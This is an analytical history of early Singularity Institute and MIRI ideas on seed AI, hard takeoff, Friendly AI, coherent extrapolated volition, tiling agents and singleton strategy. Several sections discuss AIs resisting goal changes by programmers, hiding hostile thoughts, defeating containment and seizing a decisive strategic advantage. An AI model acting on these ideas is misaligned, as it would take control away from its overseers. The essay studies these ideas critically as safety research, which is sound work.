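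Members of the Extropians list examined the codic cortex in May 2000, when a new version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* came out. Yudkowsky (2000) announced it in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived". Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that he had never understood the codic cortex. It reminded him of animals in a science-fiction novel that improve a coffee maker by instinct, though they have never tasted coffee. He argued that improving a program requires knowing what it is for, and that a fragment of a brain can't know that. He asked whether the codic cortex was supposed to be more than an optimising compiler.

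*What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described a codic cortex as a sense that would let an AI see code but would not write it. If a program followed a pointer, a stored memory address, without first checking that the address was valid, the missing check would stand out to the AI as the edge of a knife does to a person. One way to build such a sense would be to run each line of code on about a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones, and form an image of what it did. The AI would still have to think to work out the program's purpose, just as a chess champion has no special sense for chess and has to think about what he sees.

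The answer meets Finney's objection by reducing the role of the codic cortex. If understanding a program's purpose takes general intelligence, a sense for code helps an AI that already has some general intelligence but can't substitute for it. Billy Brown, another subscriber, described the codic cortex as a collection of tools that programmers could add one at a time, such as a larger short-term memory and a library of code generators. Each tool would improve the AI's programming somewhat, until the AI wrote code several orders of magnitude faster than a person. Brown's version is easier to believe, but it describes steady progress, with no obvious point at which the AI takes off.

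Two other subscribers doubted that anyone should design a mind by hand. Eugene Leitl wanted to evolve programs by mutation and selection. This method had produced more compact circuits than human designers could, although he admitted that it did not yet work for very complex tasks. Matt Gingell proposed to connect a powerful learning system to raw images and let it discover objects, causes and plans for itself. He wrote that anyone who managed that would have solved general intelligence, and that self-improvement at the level of source code would be "a historical footnote".

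Gingell's view came closest to what happened. The AI systems that write programs in the 2020s became good at it by learning from enormous numbers of examples. Nobody built them a codic cortex, or special sense for code, though one might still have been useful.

### From an industry to a private team

The *Plan* lasted eight months. According to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky marked large parts of it obsolete on 1 September 2000, five weeks after he and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute. In a note added to the *Plan*, he wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute did not intend to develop its AI as open source. A private research team would instead build the seed AI in three stages, which replaced the *Plan*'s whole sequence of languages, frameworks and products.

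He gave the new version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* as the main reason. He wrote that he now understood seed AI better and that it might take fewer resources than he had thought. The old plan would be the fallback if the problem turned out to be harder.

This was a large change from January, when he had written that even two full-time programmers were unlikely to bring about the Singularity and that no single project could afford to build a mind. Nobody had written a working part of the AI in the meantime, so the lower estimate came entirely from theory. Belief in a threshold makes such revisions easy. Someone who thinks an AI can do the rest of the work from a certain point on can remove most of the estimated cost just by concluding that the point comes earlier.

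### From code up to deliberation

Yudkowsky set out the theory again in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a draft of which appeared in April 2002. In the later paper, he blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence the way a few equations explain motion. He thought a mind needed many different parts, and that earlier researchers had tried to build its highest levels without the lower ones.

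He illustrated the mistake with arithmetic. A computer adds two 32-bit numbers by applying a few rules to their digits. A team that didn't know the rules might try to enter every sum as a separate fact, such as 21 + 16 = 37, and would need about 18 billion billion entries. He believed that programs that stored common sense as a web of linked words had a similar problem, because they contained the words but nothing that underlies them.

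His own design had five levels. His example of a triangular light bulb, which he asked readers to close their eyes and picture, helps to show what each would do:

- **Code** is the ordinary software on which everything else runs.
- **Sensory modalities** are systems for perception, such as vision or a sense for code. They also work in reverse, to produce the mental image of the bulb.
- **Concepts** are patterns that the AI can recognise in an image or impose on one. Here it imposes "triangular" on "light bulb". A flat triangle doesn't fit a solid object, so the concept has to adapt, and Yudkowsky himself saw a pyramid with rounded edges.
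- **Thoughts** are structures of concepts, much as sentences are structures of words. An example would be that a glass pyramid has sharp edges.
- **Deliberation** is a sequence of thoughts directed at a problem, such as how to make a bulb of this shape that is safe to hold.

On 5 August, Yudkowsky (2001) listed the first steps towards such a mind in *Milestones for GISAI*. The parts would first have to work separately, then produce one "choreographed" thought together. The programmers would choose this thought in advance and correct the parts until they produced it, without writing any code that worked only for that thought.

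After that, work would continue on concepts, thoughts and deliberation at the same time. The programmers would write the concept "three billiard balls" by hand. The AI would recognise three balls by recalling a stored example and matching its members one to one with the balls in front of it. The programmers would add harder cases, such as three sets of four balls. Then they would delete the concept and put the AI in a simple simulated world where the concept would be useful, to see whether the AI formed it again. The hardest step would be for the AI to form the general concept of number by itself.

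The AI's thoughts would start as fixed sentences with blanks to fill, and later combine concepts as freely as people combine words. Its deliberation would progress from one planned thought to real sequences of thoughts. Yudkowsky guessed that someone could teach it tic-tac-toe once it had those sequences and some of the early steps in the other two areas. He admitted that he had left out memory, the senses and much else that had to come before the first milestone.

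In the same message he described the three stages:

1. The AI works towards general intelligence, while simple rules that improve other rules, as in EURISKO, run in the background.
2. It uses its general intelligence to understand and redesign itself, and rewrites itself in machine code.
3. Its skills, especially in design, rise to the human level through teaching, more hardware or both, until it reaches the Singularity.

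In the message, Yudkowsky also defined *hard takeoff* in an unusual way, as self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and doesn't stop until the AI is well past human intelligence. The definition sets no time limit, so a process that took thirty years could qualify.

He also didn't claim to know where the threshold was. He thought the takeoff would probably come in the third stage, after the AI had begun to think somewhat like a person but before it matched one. But he knew only which abilities ought to be enough for a takeoff, and an AI might need fewer. He wrote that, for safety's sake, the programmers should assume a takeoff could start in either of the first two stages.

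The 2002 paper gives Yudkowsky's fullest reasons for expecting self-improvement to go far once it started. He repeated his 1998 point that the human brain never redesigned itself, and now called progress without such redesign *weakly self-improving*. He added that a seed AI could absorb new hardware. He calculated that computing power that doubled every eighteen months would grow sixfold in 3.9 years, while the prefrontal part of the brain had taken five million years of human evolution to grow as much.

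He wrote that no known process was fully self-improving, so he had no example from which to judge how fast one would improve. In the paper, he also wrote that a young AI would understand only small parts of itself and would need its programmers to tell it what counted as an improvement. Seed AI was therefore not a shortcut to general intelligence, because people would have to build much of that intelligence themselves before self-improvement could help.

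### What the institute built

Flare was the institute's only software project in these years. According to Timelines, the institute formally began developing it on 23 July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin and cancelled it in 2003. Aicore and Elisson were planned but never built. The institute did not form its private team either, and in April 2003 Yudkowsky told his mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers".

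Nobody built a seed AI by the 2005 or 2010 deadline. Nobody built nanotechnological weapons by then either, and the self-copying molecular machines that Yudkowsky thought were about a decade away still do not exist. His mistake about nanotechnology undermines the case for haste. He had been prepared to accept risks in order to finish by 2010, but he could have taken another ten years to make the AI safer without nanotechnological weapons arriving first.

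### When speed stopped looking safe

Yudkowsky was willing to hurry partly because he believed at first that greater intelligence brings greater morality. On this view, a superintelligence would work out what was right and do it, whatever goals its programmers had given it. The early documents fit this belief. The 1998 contents list of *Coding a Transhuman AI* includes "Interim Goal Systems" and "No Asimov Laws", a reference to the fixed rules robots obey in Isaac Asimov's stories. In the *Plan*, the seed AI improves itself until it can decide what to do next, and Yudkowsky wrote that humanity could not risk being picky about what kind of Singularity it got.

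The belief combines two claims: that there are moral truths which a more intelligent mind is better able to discover, and that a mind which discovers them will act on them. Even if the first is true, the second doesn't follow. An AI might know exactly what people would condemn and use that knowledge only to avoid getting caught.

The *Plan*'s method for choosing between actions shows how much depended on this. Yudkowsky proposed multiplying the probability of each possible future by its value, adding up the results, and taking the action with the highest total. Suppose haste raises the chance of a Singularity from 30% to 50%, and the alternative is always a disastrous war. If every Singularity is good, haste raises the chance of a good future by 20 percentage points. But if a hurried AI turns out well 50% of the time and a careful one 90% of the time, the chance of a good future is 25% with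 haste and 27% without it. The slower course is then better, even though it makes war more likely.

Yudkowsky gave up the belief gradually. He later used the term "naturalistic awakening" for his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Timelines places this between 2000 and 2003, the same years in which MIRI turned to safety. He had never relied on the belief completely, since even the *Plan* called for precautions in the AI's goals once it could rewrite its own code. By August 2001 he was telling his readers to finish the work on Friendly AI before a hard takeoff began.

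He still believed in the threshold and in a fast takeoff, but he now saw both as reasons not to rush. An AI that might pass human intelligence within days had been his best hope of stopping a war. But if its goals could be wrong, people might have only those few days to notice and correct them, so the goals had to be right before the takeoff began.

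## Designing goals that survive self-modification

After Yudkowsky gave up the belief that a superintelligence would become moral on its own, the Singularity Institute had to find a way to give an AI good goals and preserve them while the AI rewrote the rest of itself. The AI might start with good goals and lose them through a mistake in one of its own changes, or it might preserve goals that were wrong from the start. Fixing one problem can make the other worse, because goals that are protected against accidental change are usually also harder to correct deliberately.

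### Engineering for the worst takeoff

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was the institute's first answer of nearly book length. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would benefit people and not harm them, both when it could first make real-world plans and after it had advanced far beyond that point. This requirement rules out any safeguard that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false.

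He took his standard of caution from engineering. Someone who forecasts the income from a toll bridge is being cautious if they assume half the expected traffic. The engineer who designs the bridge is being cautious if they assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. In the same way, a cautious forecaster expects AI to improve slowly, but a cautious designer prepares for it to improve very fast. Yudkowsky listed thirteen assumptions that are conservative in the designer's sense:

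| Assumption | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The AI redesigns itself quickly and without help | Relying on people or on experience of the world to keep its goals on course |
| A self-modifying program without general intelligence can start the process | Waiting until the AI seems nearly human before taking precautions |
| Takeoff lasts hours or weeks | Finding and fixing problems while it happens |
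| The AI's intelligence, beliefs and philosophy change drastically | Goals that make sense only to its first version |
| The AI has its own nanotechnology | Relying on its need for people to make it cooperate |
| The first version has to work | Pulling the plug and trying again |
| The hardware fails and the software has bugs | Goals that one small error could destroy |
| The AI runs on irregular or untrusted hardware | Safeguards that work on only one kind of machine |
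| The AI could probably hide hostile thoughts | Checking its goals by looking inside it |
| The AI understands its own goals and can rewrite them | Locks that hold only because it can't open them |
| There are many AIs with different goals | A design that works only for a single AI |
| One hostile AI among millions can do severe damage | Relying on the majority of AIs to restrain the rest |
| The programmers make basic philosophical mistakes | A design that works only if its makers were right |

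Yudkowsky also considered it conservative to assume that nobody can constrain an AI by force. He thought a hostile superintelligence would probably mean a total loss for humanity even if its makers locked it in a basement with only a text terminal and no internet access.

He assumed a fast takeoff partly out of caution and partly because he thought it the most likely scenario. He also gave a reason to prepare for one even if it was unlikely. A traffic-control AI can harm a few million people, while a superintelligence can affect billions and the whole future. He wrote that, by strict arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of a superintelligence should count as much as the certainty of a traffic-control AI.

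Conservative assumptions are harder to satisfy when designing an AI than when designing a bridge. Engineers know how to make a bridge stronger, and the extra steel is fairly cheap. In 2001 nobody knew how to make a powerful AI safe even under mild assumptions, and the conservative ones ruled out trial and error, which is how engineers usually learn. Yudkowsky admitted that a designer can make assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible, but he advised against abandoning conservative assumptions too soon.

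### Goals as estimates

Since programmers were almost certain to make mistakes, Yudkowsky spent less effort on what the AI should value than on how to make it help correct its own values. An AI with fixed goals would resist correction. Suppose it has three goals and its programmers want to delete one. Its future self will pursue all three only if it stops them, so stopping them is better by the goals it has now.

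Yudkowsky's remedy was *external reference semantics*, in which the AI treats its goals as an uncertain estimate of something outside itself, the Friendliness that its programmers were trying to describe. In his example, an AI thinks an action has a 90% chance of being Friendly, and knows that its programmers object to most unfriendly actions and hardly ever to Friendly ones. If they object, the chance that the action is unfriendly rises from 10% to 99.9%. The AI has no reason to resist the objection, because the objection helps it find out what its goal really is.

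Uncertainty about its goals isn't enough to make an AI safe. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that decides its real goal is to make its programmer satisfied with its goals. It accepts every correction and then offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction.

Once the AI can predict everything its programmers would say, their objections give it no new information, so it has no need to wait for them. Yudkowsky called this point the Bayesian Boundary, and he expected a Friendly AI beyond it to follow the instructions that the programmers would have given for good reasons. But if the AI is wrong about those instructions, the programmers can no longer correct it by objecting.

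Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to learn the reasons behind moral judgements. If the programmers tell it that an action is wrong but aren't sure why, it should assume that a good reason exists and keep looking for it, even after finding a flaw in the reason they gave.

The programmers might make mistakes in the system that holds the AI's goals as well as in the goals themselves. To address this, Yudkowsky proposed *causal validity semantics*, in which the AI traces its design back to its programmers and separates what they intended from accidental errors. If an AI means to type "friendly" and a stray *q* appears after "fr", it deletes the *q*, and it should treat a programmer's slip or a memory error in its own code the same way. If the programmers came to believe that their whole approach was wrong, including causal validity semantics, the AI should be able to agree and rewrite itself.

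The typing example is easy because the AI already knows how to spell the word. It has no such standard for checking whether its makers' moral views are mistaken, because it has to judge them by principles it got from the same people. Yudkowsky thought a rich enough set of principles could correct one another, as they do in a human philosopher, but he called this conclusion "very tentative".

### An alarm for an early takeoff

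None of these designs would help if the takeoff came before the programmers had finished them. Yudkowsky pointed out that when Lenat first switched on EURISKO, the only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible. He contrasted this with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They allegedly put the chance at three in a million, and three of them later wrote a paper to show it couldn't happen.

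As a stopgap, he proposed that every self-improving program, however primitive, should count its own improvements. In his example, the program normally makes about 1,000 a day:

- At 50,000 improvements that no programmer has approved, it stops improving itself and calls the programmers.
- At 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down.

The program would check the count after every improvement, because a fast machine could go a very long way in an hour.

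Yudkowsky recognised several gaps in this scheme. The counter treats all improvements as equal, so it would miss a takeoff that came from a few large ones, and it would also miss any takeoff that ended before the 50,000th improvement. An AI that understood its own code might notice that something had switched off its self-improvement and treat this as a fault. He therefore wanted a more advanced AI to have its own reason to stop, which was that too much change without guidance could lead it away from Friendliness.

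The counter is the most practical idea in the document and depends least on the assumption of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky expected almost every alarm to be false, but he thought programmers would still want one because they wouldn't want a program left running overnight to have changed beyond recognition by morning.

### Hibbard's criticism

The institute also published a short set of guidelines for AI developers, based on the same ideas. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought that they dealt with the wrong problem. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, made four criticisms:

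- **They ignored politics.** Corporations and governments will own the most powerful AIs and give them values such as profit or military power. Only a public movement and enforced regulation can make those AIs protect everyone.
- **They left key terms undefined.** The programmers or the AI would have to decide what "valid", "good" and "mistaken" meant, so a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself.
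- **They gave the AI no values to start with.** It would have to become superintelligent before it could work out what Friendliness was, and nothing specified what would guide it until then.
- **They used an inadequate model of intelligence.** The institute relied on Bayesian reasoning, which adjusts probabilities as evidence comes in. Hibbard thought that sensory experience and learning from rewards were more fundamental.

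Yudkowsky replied the next day. He conceded that *Creating Friendly AI* was incomplete and that the theory would not be finished until it specified how to teach the AI. He conceded less on politics, arguing that anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could also give it values fair to all of humanity. He described fights over an AI's values as fights over "who gets to commit suicide", because anyone without that knowledge would lose control of the AI whatever values they intended.

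He also listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, including that there would be no seed AI, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI. He said he worried only about AIs capable of a hard takeoff, and that he might dismiss disputes over other programs as "ordinary politics".

Hibbard objected that he had never said most of this. But when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that the main disagreement was about the speed of takeoff, Hibbard confirmed that he expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity. He thought that an AI, like a person, would need long experience to use its intelligence well. This delay would give the public time to become frightened and politicians time to act. He accepted that regulation would come too late if the change was very quick.

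Hibbard proposed giving an AI simple initial values, based on recognising happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. He expected these values to grow richer as the AI learned, much as a baby's liking for milk and warmth grows into love for its mother. Yudkowsky answered that such an AI would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", which could also satisfy its values.

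The objection exposes a serious fault in the proposal, even without a fast takeoff, because an AI that took thirty years to gain that power could still use it the same way. But the objection doesn't address who would own the AI. Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a good outcome, and said that no supporter of regulation had ever done so. Hibbard replied that his case rested on the danger of having no regulation, and he later posted a draft.

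### What humanity would want

Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that an AI's values should represent the whole species. A year later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggested how to find those values. It begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition*, or what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B.

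The proposal was to have an AI work out the volition of humanity in roughly the following way:

1. It models people's minds, in as much detail as it needs.
2. It predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.
3. It estimates how far to rely on each prediction. *Spread* measures how uncertain the prediction is, *muddle* how much a person's wishes conflict, and *distance* how hard it would be to explain the result to that person today.
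4. It looks for *coherence*, which is strong agreement among many people without strong opposition. A clear, strong preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.
5. It acts where it finds coherence, and requires more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one. If it finds no coherence, it fails safely, for example by shutting down.

Yudkowsky called the process an *initial dynamic* because its main task was to find out what humanity would want to replace it with. That might be a different AI, a set of laws or nothing at all. Within two days he decided that he had confused this task with describing a pleasant world to live in, and he added a note to the essay saying it was already obsolete.

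If programmers could change an AI's goals later, they would not need such an elaborate design. They could give it modest goals, watch the results and revise the goals every year. But Yudkowsky expected a moment when "the last decision is made and the AI set irrevocably in motion", after which the programmers would have no special role. Any moral mistake they had built in might then last forever. He noted that much of the America of 2000 would have horrified an American of 1800, and expected people today to be just as wrong about some things. The programmers therefore needed to hand over control without making their own morality permanent.

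He considered one final check, a *Last Judge* who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. The programmers could also switch the AI off before the handover, but they could not steer it. He would allow them about three attempts in all, so they couldn't keep trying until they got a result they liked.

Yudkowsky accepted that the result might be bad. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after the extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because that would impose his own morality on everyone. The essay described what he wanted but gave no method for building it.

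Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) called the collective volition proposal an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined terms such as "valid" and "good", but objected that it still discounted politics before the singularity. Counting everyone's wishes equally doesn't help if the organisation that builds the first powerful AI decides to count only its own. Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010) restated the idea for machine ethics researchers as an alternative to programming a particular moral theory into an AI.

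### Why an AI would protect its goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would try to protect its goals. He called this a *drive*, by which he meant a tendency that will be present unless designers deliberately counteract it. The argument generalises Yudkowsky's example of the AI with three goals:

1. The AI has goals and chooses the actions that it predicts will achieve them best.
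2. Being more capable helps with almost any goal, so the AI will study its own workings and try to improve them.
3. To choose between improvements, it has to decide how much each goal matters. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro's example is a program that wants to play both chess and checkers and has to weigh one against the other. It can do this with a *utility function*, which gives every possible outcome a number.
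4. The AI can predict that, if its utility function changes, its future self will work towards different outcomes.
5. It judges this prediction by its present utility function, which will nearly always give such a future a lower number.
6. Therefore it will usually try to prevent changes to its utility function, including changes that its programmers want to make.

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) illustrated the argument with Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill people and would therefore refuse a pill that made him want to. They concluded that an AI that prefers to be Friendly will also prefer to stay Friendly, so it needs no separate conscience to hold it back. But by the same argument, an AI whose programmers get its goals slightly wrong will prefer to keep the wrong goals.

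An AI does not always serve its goals best by keeping them. Yudkowsky noted in 2001 that if people threaten to destroy an AI unless it changes its goals, changing them may serve those goals better than refusing, although cheating would serve them better still.

A broader objection is that many systems pursue goals without protecting them. A chess program chooses moves that win games, but it doesn't resist retraining, because it predicts only what happens on the board. People plan for the long term, yet they often accept changes to their values. For example, someone may decide to have a child knowing that parenthood will change what they care about.

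In reply to the chess example, Omohundro's argument implies that an AI that improves itself can't limit its predictions to the board, because it has to predict the effects of changing its own code, which includes its goals. The human example shows only that goals can include a wish to grow or change, and a designer would have to deliberately give an AI such a wish.

This reply is convincing for a seed AI, which is designed to reason about its own code. It is weaker for a program that improves only because people retrain it, since such a program may never consider its own goals. The argument does not depend on the speed of takeoff, although a fast takeoff would leave people less time to overcome an AI's resistance.

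### Trusting a successor

An AI may try to keep its goals and fail. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky divided Friendly AI into three problems and described one of them, keeping a well-specified goal constant during self-modification, as "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". By 2013, it had become one of the institute's main research subjects.

Yudkowsky and colleagues explained that the standard had to be so high because an AI might make a million successive changes to its code, and every one would have to avoid catastrophe. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of disaster, the chance of getting through all of them would be only about 37%. Testing can rarely show that a risk is much smaller than one in a million, but a mathematical proof might.

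Early AI safety researchers hoped for a guarantee about what an AI was trying to do, including when it rewrote itself. They didn't expect to prove that it would succeed in everything it tried. Similarly, a programmer could check that the chess computer Deep Blue was searching for winning positions, but nobody could have proved that it would beat Garry Kasparov.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) examined a simple mathematical version of the problem. An agent *tiles* if it approves building a successor very like itself, with similar goals, which can then approve another, like a pattern of tiles repeating across a floor.

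Suppose that an agent reasons in a formal system called T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. It takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. Now it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It can't predict exactly what a better planner will do, so it has to reason about the successor's actions in general:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
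2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

It seems odd to doubt that whatever T proves is true, since the agent relies on proofs in T whenever it acts. But the agent also has to prove this within T, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents it. Write □S for "T proves S". Löb's theorem is:

If T proves (□S → S), then T proves S.

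T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. For example, S might state that some future action is safe. To trust its successor's proof of S, the agent would first have to prove S itself. It would have to do this for every action the successor might take, which is the work it was building the successor to do.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence, L, that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then S is true." Start by supposing that T proves (□S → S). Then T can reason as follows:

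1. Suppose that T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then S is true", because that is what L says.
2. T also proves that it proves L, because it can check its own proofs.
3. From these two facts, T proves S.
4. By the starting assumption, if T proves S, then S is true. So if T proves L, then S is true.
5. The last statement is L itself, so T has now proved L.
6. Since T has proved L, step 4 gives S, and T has proved S.

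The agent can't solve this problem by adding a rule to T that everything the enlarged system proves is true. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged system would prove every statement, including that 1 = 2 and that every deadly action is safe. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to establish trust the *Löbian obstacle*.

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system. Let T₁ be the system T with the added axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T. Each change uses up one level, so an agent that starts with a million levels can make a million changes before none are left.

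Starting at a higher level only delays the point when the levels run out. An agent making a million changes a second would use up a trillion levels in less than twelve days. Each successor would also have to accept a weaker logic than its parent's, even though it was built to be better.

A real AI would probably not get stuck in exactly this way, because it wouldn't require a complete proof before every action. The result matters mainly as a test of the theory. The simplest precise model of an agent that improves itself safely could not approve even a successor equal to itself, so the institute did not yet have a model in which goals provably survived self-modification.

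### One problem among several

In December 2014 MIRI published a technical research agenda by two of its researchers, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. They placed the obstacle under *Vingean reflection*, the problem of reasoning reliably about a more intelligent agent whose exact actions one can't predict. The name refers to Vinge, who had made the same point about forecasting the world after the singularity. The agenda set it beside five other problems:

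- **Realistic world models:** how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself.
- **Decision theory:** how it should compare its options, for example when others can predict its choice.
- **Logical uncertainty:** how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't yet proved or disproved.
- **Error tolerance:** how to build an agent that doesn't resist correction when its designers have made a mistake.
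- **Value specification:** how to give it the right goals, perhaps by having it learn them.

Only Vingean reflection is specifically about an AI that designs its own successor. External reference semantics was supposed to solve the problem of error tolerance, which the institute still considered open thirteen years later.

The most promising work on the obstacle replaced proof with probability. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that a system of probabilities can describe itself with an error as small as one likes, but they did not give a practical way to compute such a system. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described the logical inductor, an algorithm that gradually learns to trust its own future beliefs about mathematics but is far too slow to use.

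Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can trust its successor without being certain that all the successor's conclusions are true. Armstrong did not show that such agents would tile. The paper sketches basic results for agents that choose whatever gives the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It studies several versions of *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before seeing any evidence.

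Using probability instead of proof avoids the logical obstacle, but it brings back a small risk of error in every change, which proof had promised to remove. The AI can take many such risks if someone can notice a bad change and reverse it, but if the takeoff is so fast that every change is final, the combined risk of a million changes may be too high.

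## One project and one chance: the strategy built on a fast takeoff

If one AI could outgrow every human institution within days, it would matter enormously who built it. The Singularity Institute concluded that the most careful people available should build the first such AI, because nobody would get a second try. The argument is spread over many documents, but its steps are these:

| Step | Depends on speed | Depends on locality |
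|---|---|---|
| 1. An AI that passes the threshold goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or less. | Yes | No |
| 2. No rival project is close enough behind to catch up. | Yes | Yes |
| 3. The first system therefore becomes strong enough to overcome all opposition, including attempts to correct it. | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Unless its makers take great care, its goals will be disastrous for people. | No | No |
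| 5. Its makers therefore get only one attempt. | Mostly | Partly |
| 6. Someone will build such a system sooner or later, and nobody can prevent it. | No | No |
| 7. The most careful group should therefore build it first. | Yes | Yes |

Suppose one project is three months ahead of the next. If a takeoff lasts a week, the leader will finish long before the runner-up begins. If it lasts ten years, both projects will go through nearly all of it at the same time, and a three-month lead will matter little. Even a very fast takeoff need not be confined to one project. Hanson later argued against Yudkowsky that if projects regularly bought or copied each other's improvements, many systems might cross the threshold at about the same time.

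A slow takeoff involving many projects would still carry some of the danger. Careless developers could give their AIs disastrous goals, and humans might gradually and permanently lose control. But people would have many chances to notice mistakes along the way. Which project came first would also matter much less, because making one system safe would not protect against the hundreds of others being developed at the same time.

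### One operating system for the Solar System

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky expected that the first system, if it turned out well, would choose the *Sysop Scenario*, named after the system operator who runs a computer network. The AI would become the operating system of the Solar System. People could do as they liked with the matter they owned unless they tried to harm someone. A person who tried to turn their matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get something like an error message.

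Yudkowsky thought this would follow quickly from a hard takeoff. As in his *Plan* from the year before, the AI would develop nanotechnology and spread microscopic machines over the Earth. But now it would also build or become the Sysop, and offer everyone a choice between staying on Earth and becoming an upload with a six-billionth share of the Solar System.

He wanted a single system because he thought that a world of independent superintelligences would not stay peaceful. He compared adding superintelligences to turning over cards in a deck, where the ace of spades has to come up eventually. If each new superintelligence had a 1% chance of being an aggressor, for example, there would be a 63% chance of at least one aggressor among the first hundred. And if defences became too strong for any aggressor to break, they would also protect a ruler who created trillions of minds to torture.

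These are reasons to have some authority over powerful AIs, even if the AIs arrive slowly. In a fast takeoff, that authority would be an AI that nobody had elected, because there would be no time to set up anything else.

Yudkowsky stressed that the AI, not the programmers, would make this choice. If it concluded that no single system should have so much power, it would set up several independent civilisations. He himself thought that people fear power because humans evolved to abuse it, and he saw no good reason for a Friendly AI not to acquire as much power as it could. If he was wrong about that and the AI made the same mistake, nobody could overrule it.

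The public would not have had a say either. If a project was in the middle of a hard takeoff, Yudkowsky wanted it to call the institute's specialist in Friendliness, and the specialist to tell nobody else, "including me", because he feared the news would set off a worldwide panic.

He also argued against trying to stop the technology altogether. Suppose a ban has a 5% chance of removing all risk, and otherwise leaves a 90% risk of extinction. The total risk is then 85.5%, far worse than a plan with a 20% risk. People may still prefer the ban because it offers some hope of complete safety. This result depends on the chance that a ban works, and he had no evidence for the 5% figure.

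### Singletons and decisive advantages

Bostrom supplied more general terms for the same ideas. He used *singleton* to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The Sysop would be a singleton, and so would a democratic world government or a global dictatorship. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he called a lead large enough for complete world domination a *decisive strategic advantage*.

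He argued that the chance of such an advantage depends on how long a takeoff lasts compared with the usual gap between competing projects. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, probably only one project will be going through it at a time, while if it lasts decades, several projects probably will be. For lengths in between, either could happen.

Those who have a decisive advantage may also choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and may have been able to dominate the world, but it did not try. Bostrom answered that human leaders avoid huge gambles, worry about whether their subordinates will obey, and often settle for less than total control, while an AI might do none of these things. This answer is reasonable for an AI that acts on its own, but it applies less well to a group of people who control a powerful AI.

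### "Someone" is us

In a video posted online in 2011, Yudkowsky said that his job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one. He summed up the reasoning behind the institute as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

Even if someone has to build a Friendly AI, the institute should do it only if it is capable of it and no better-placed group will. By then, a former colleague had attacked the earlier steps of the argument.

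Ben Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source project to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's. The institute helped fund OpenCog in 2008 and gave him the title of director of research. After the institute's supporters filled his blog with warnings that he might kill everyone, Goertzel (2010) replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The Scary Idea was that anyone who built an advanced AGI without something close to a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race.

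Goertzel wrote that he had never seen a clear argument for this, so he put one together from what he had heard and read:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon drift away from them.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it.
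- A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably Friendly design will probably produce an AI with no respect for people's right to exist.

He found the first point plausible and doubted the others. He thought human values were fairly robust because they have changed a great deal over history without collapsing. He considered a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely until an AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual.

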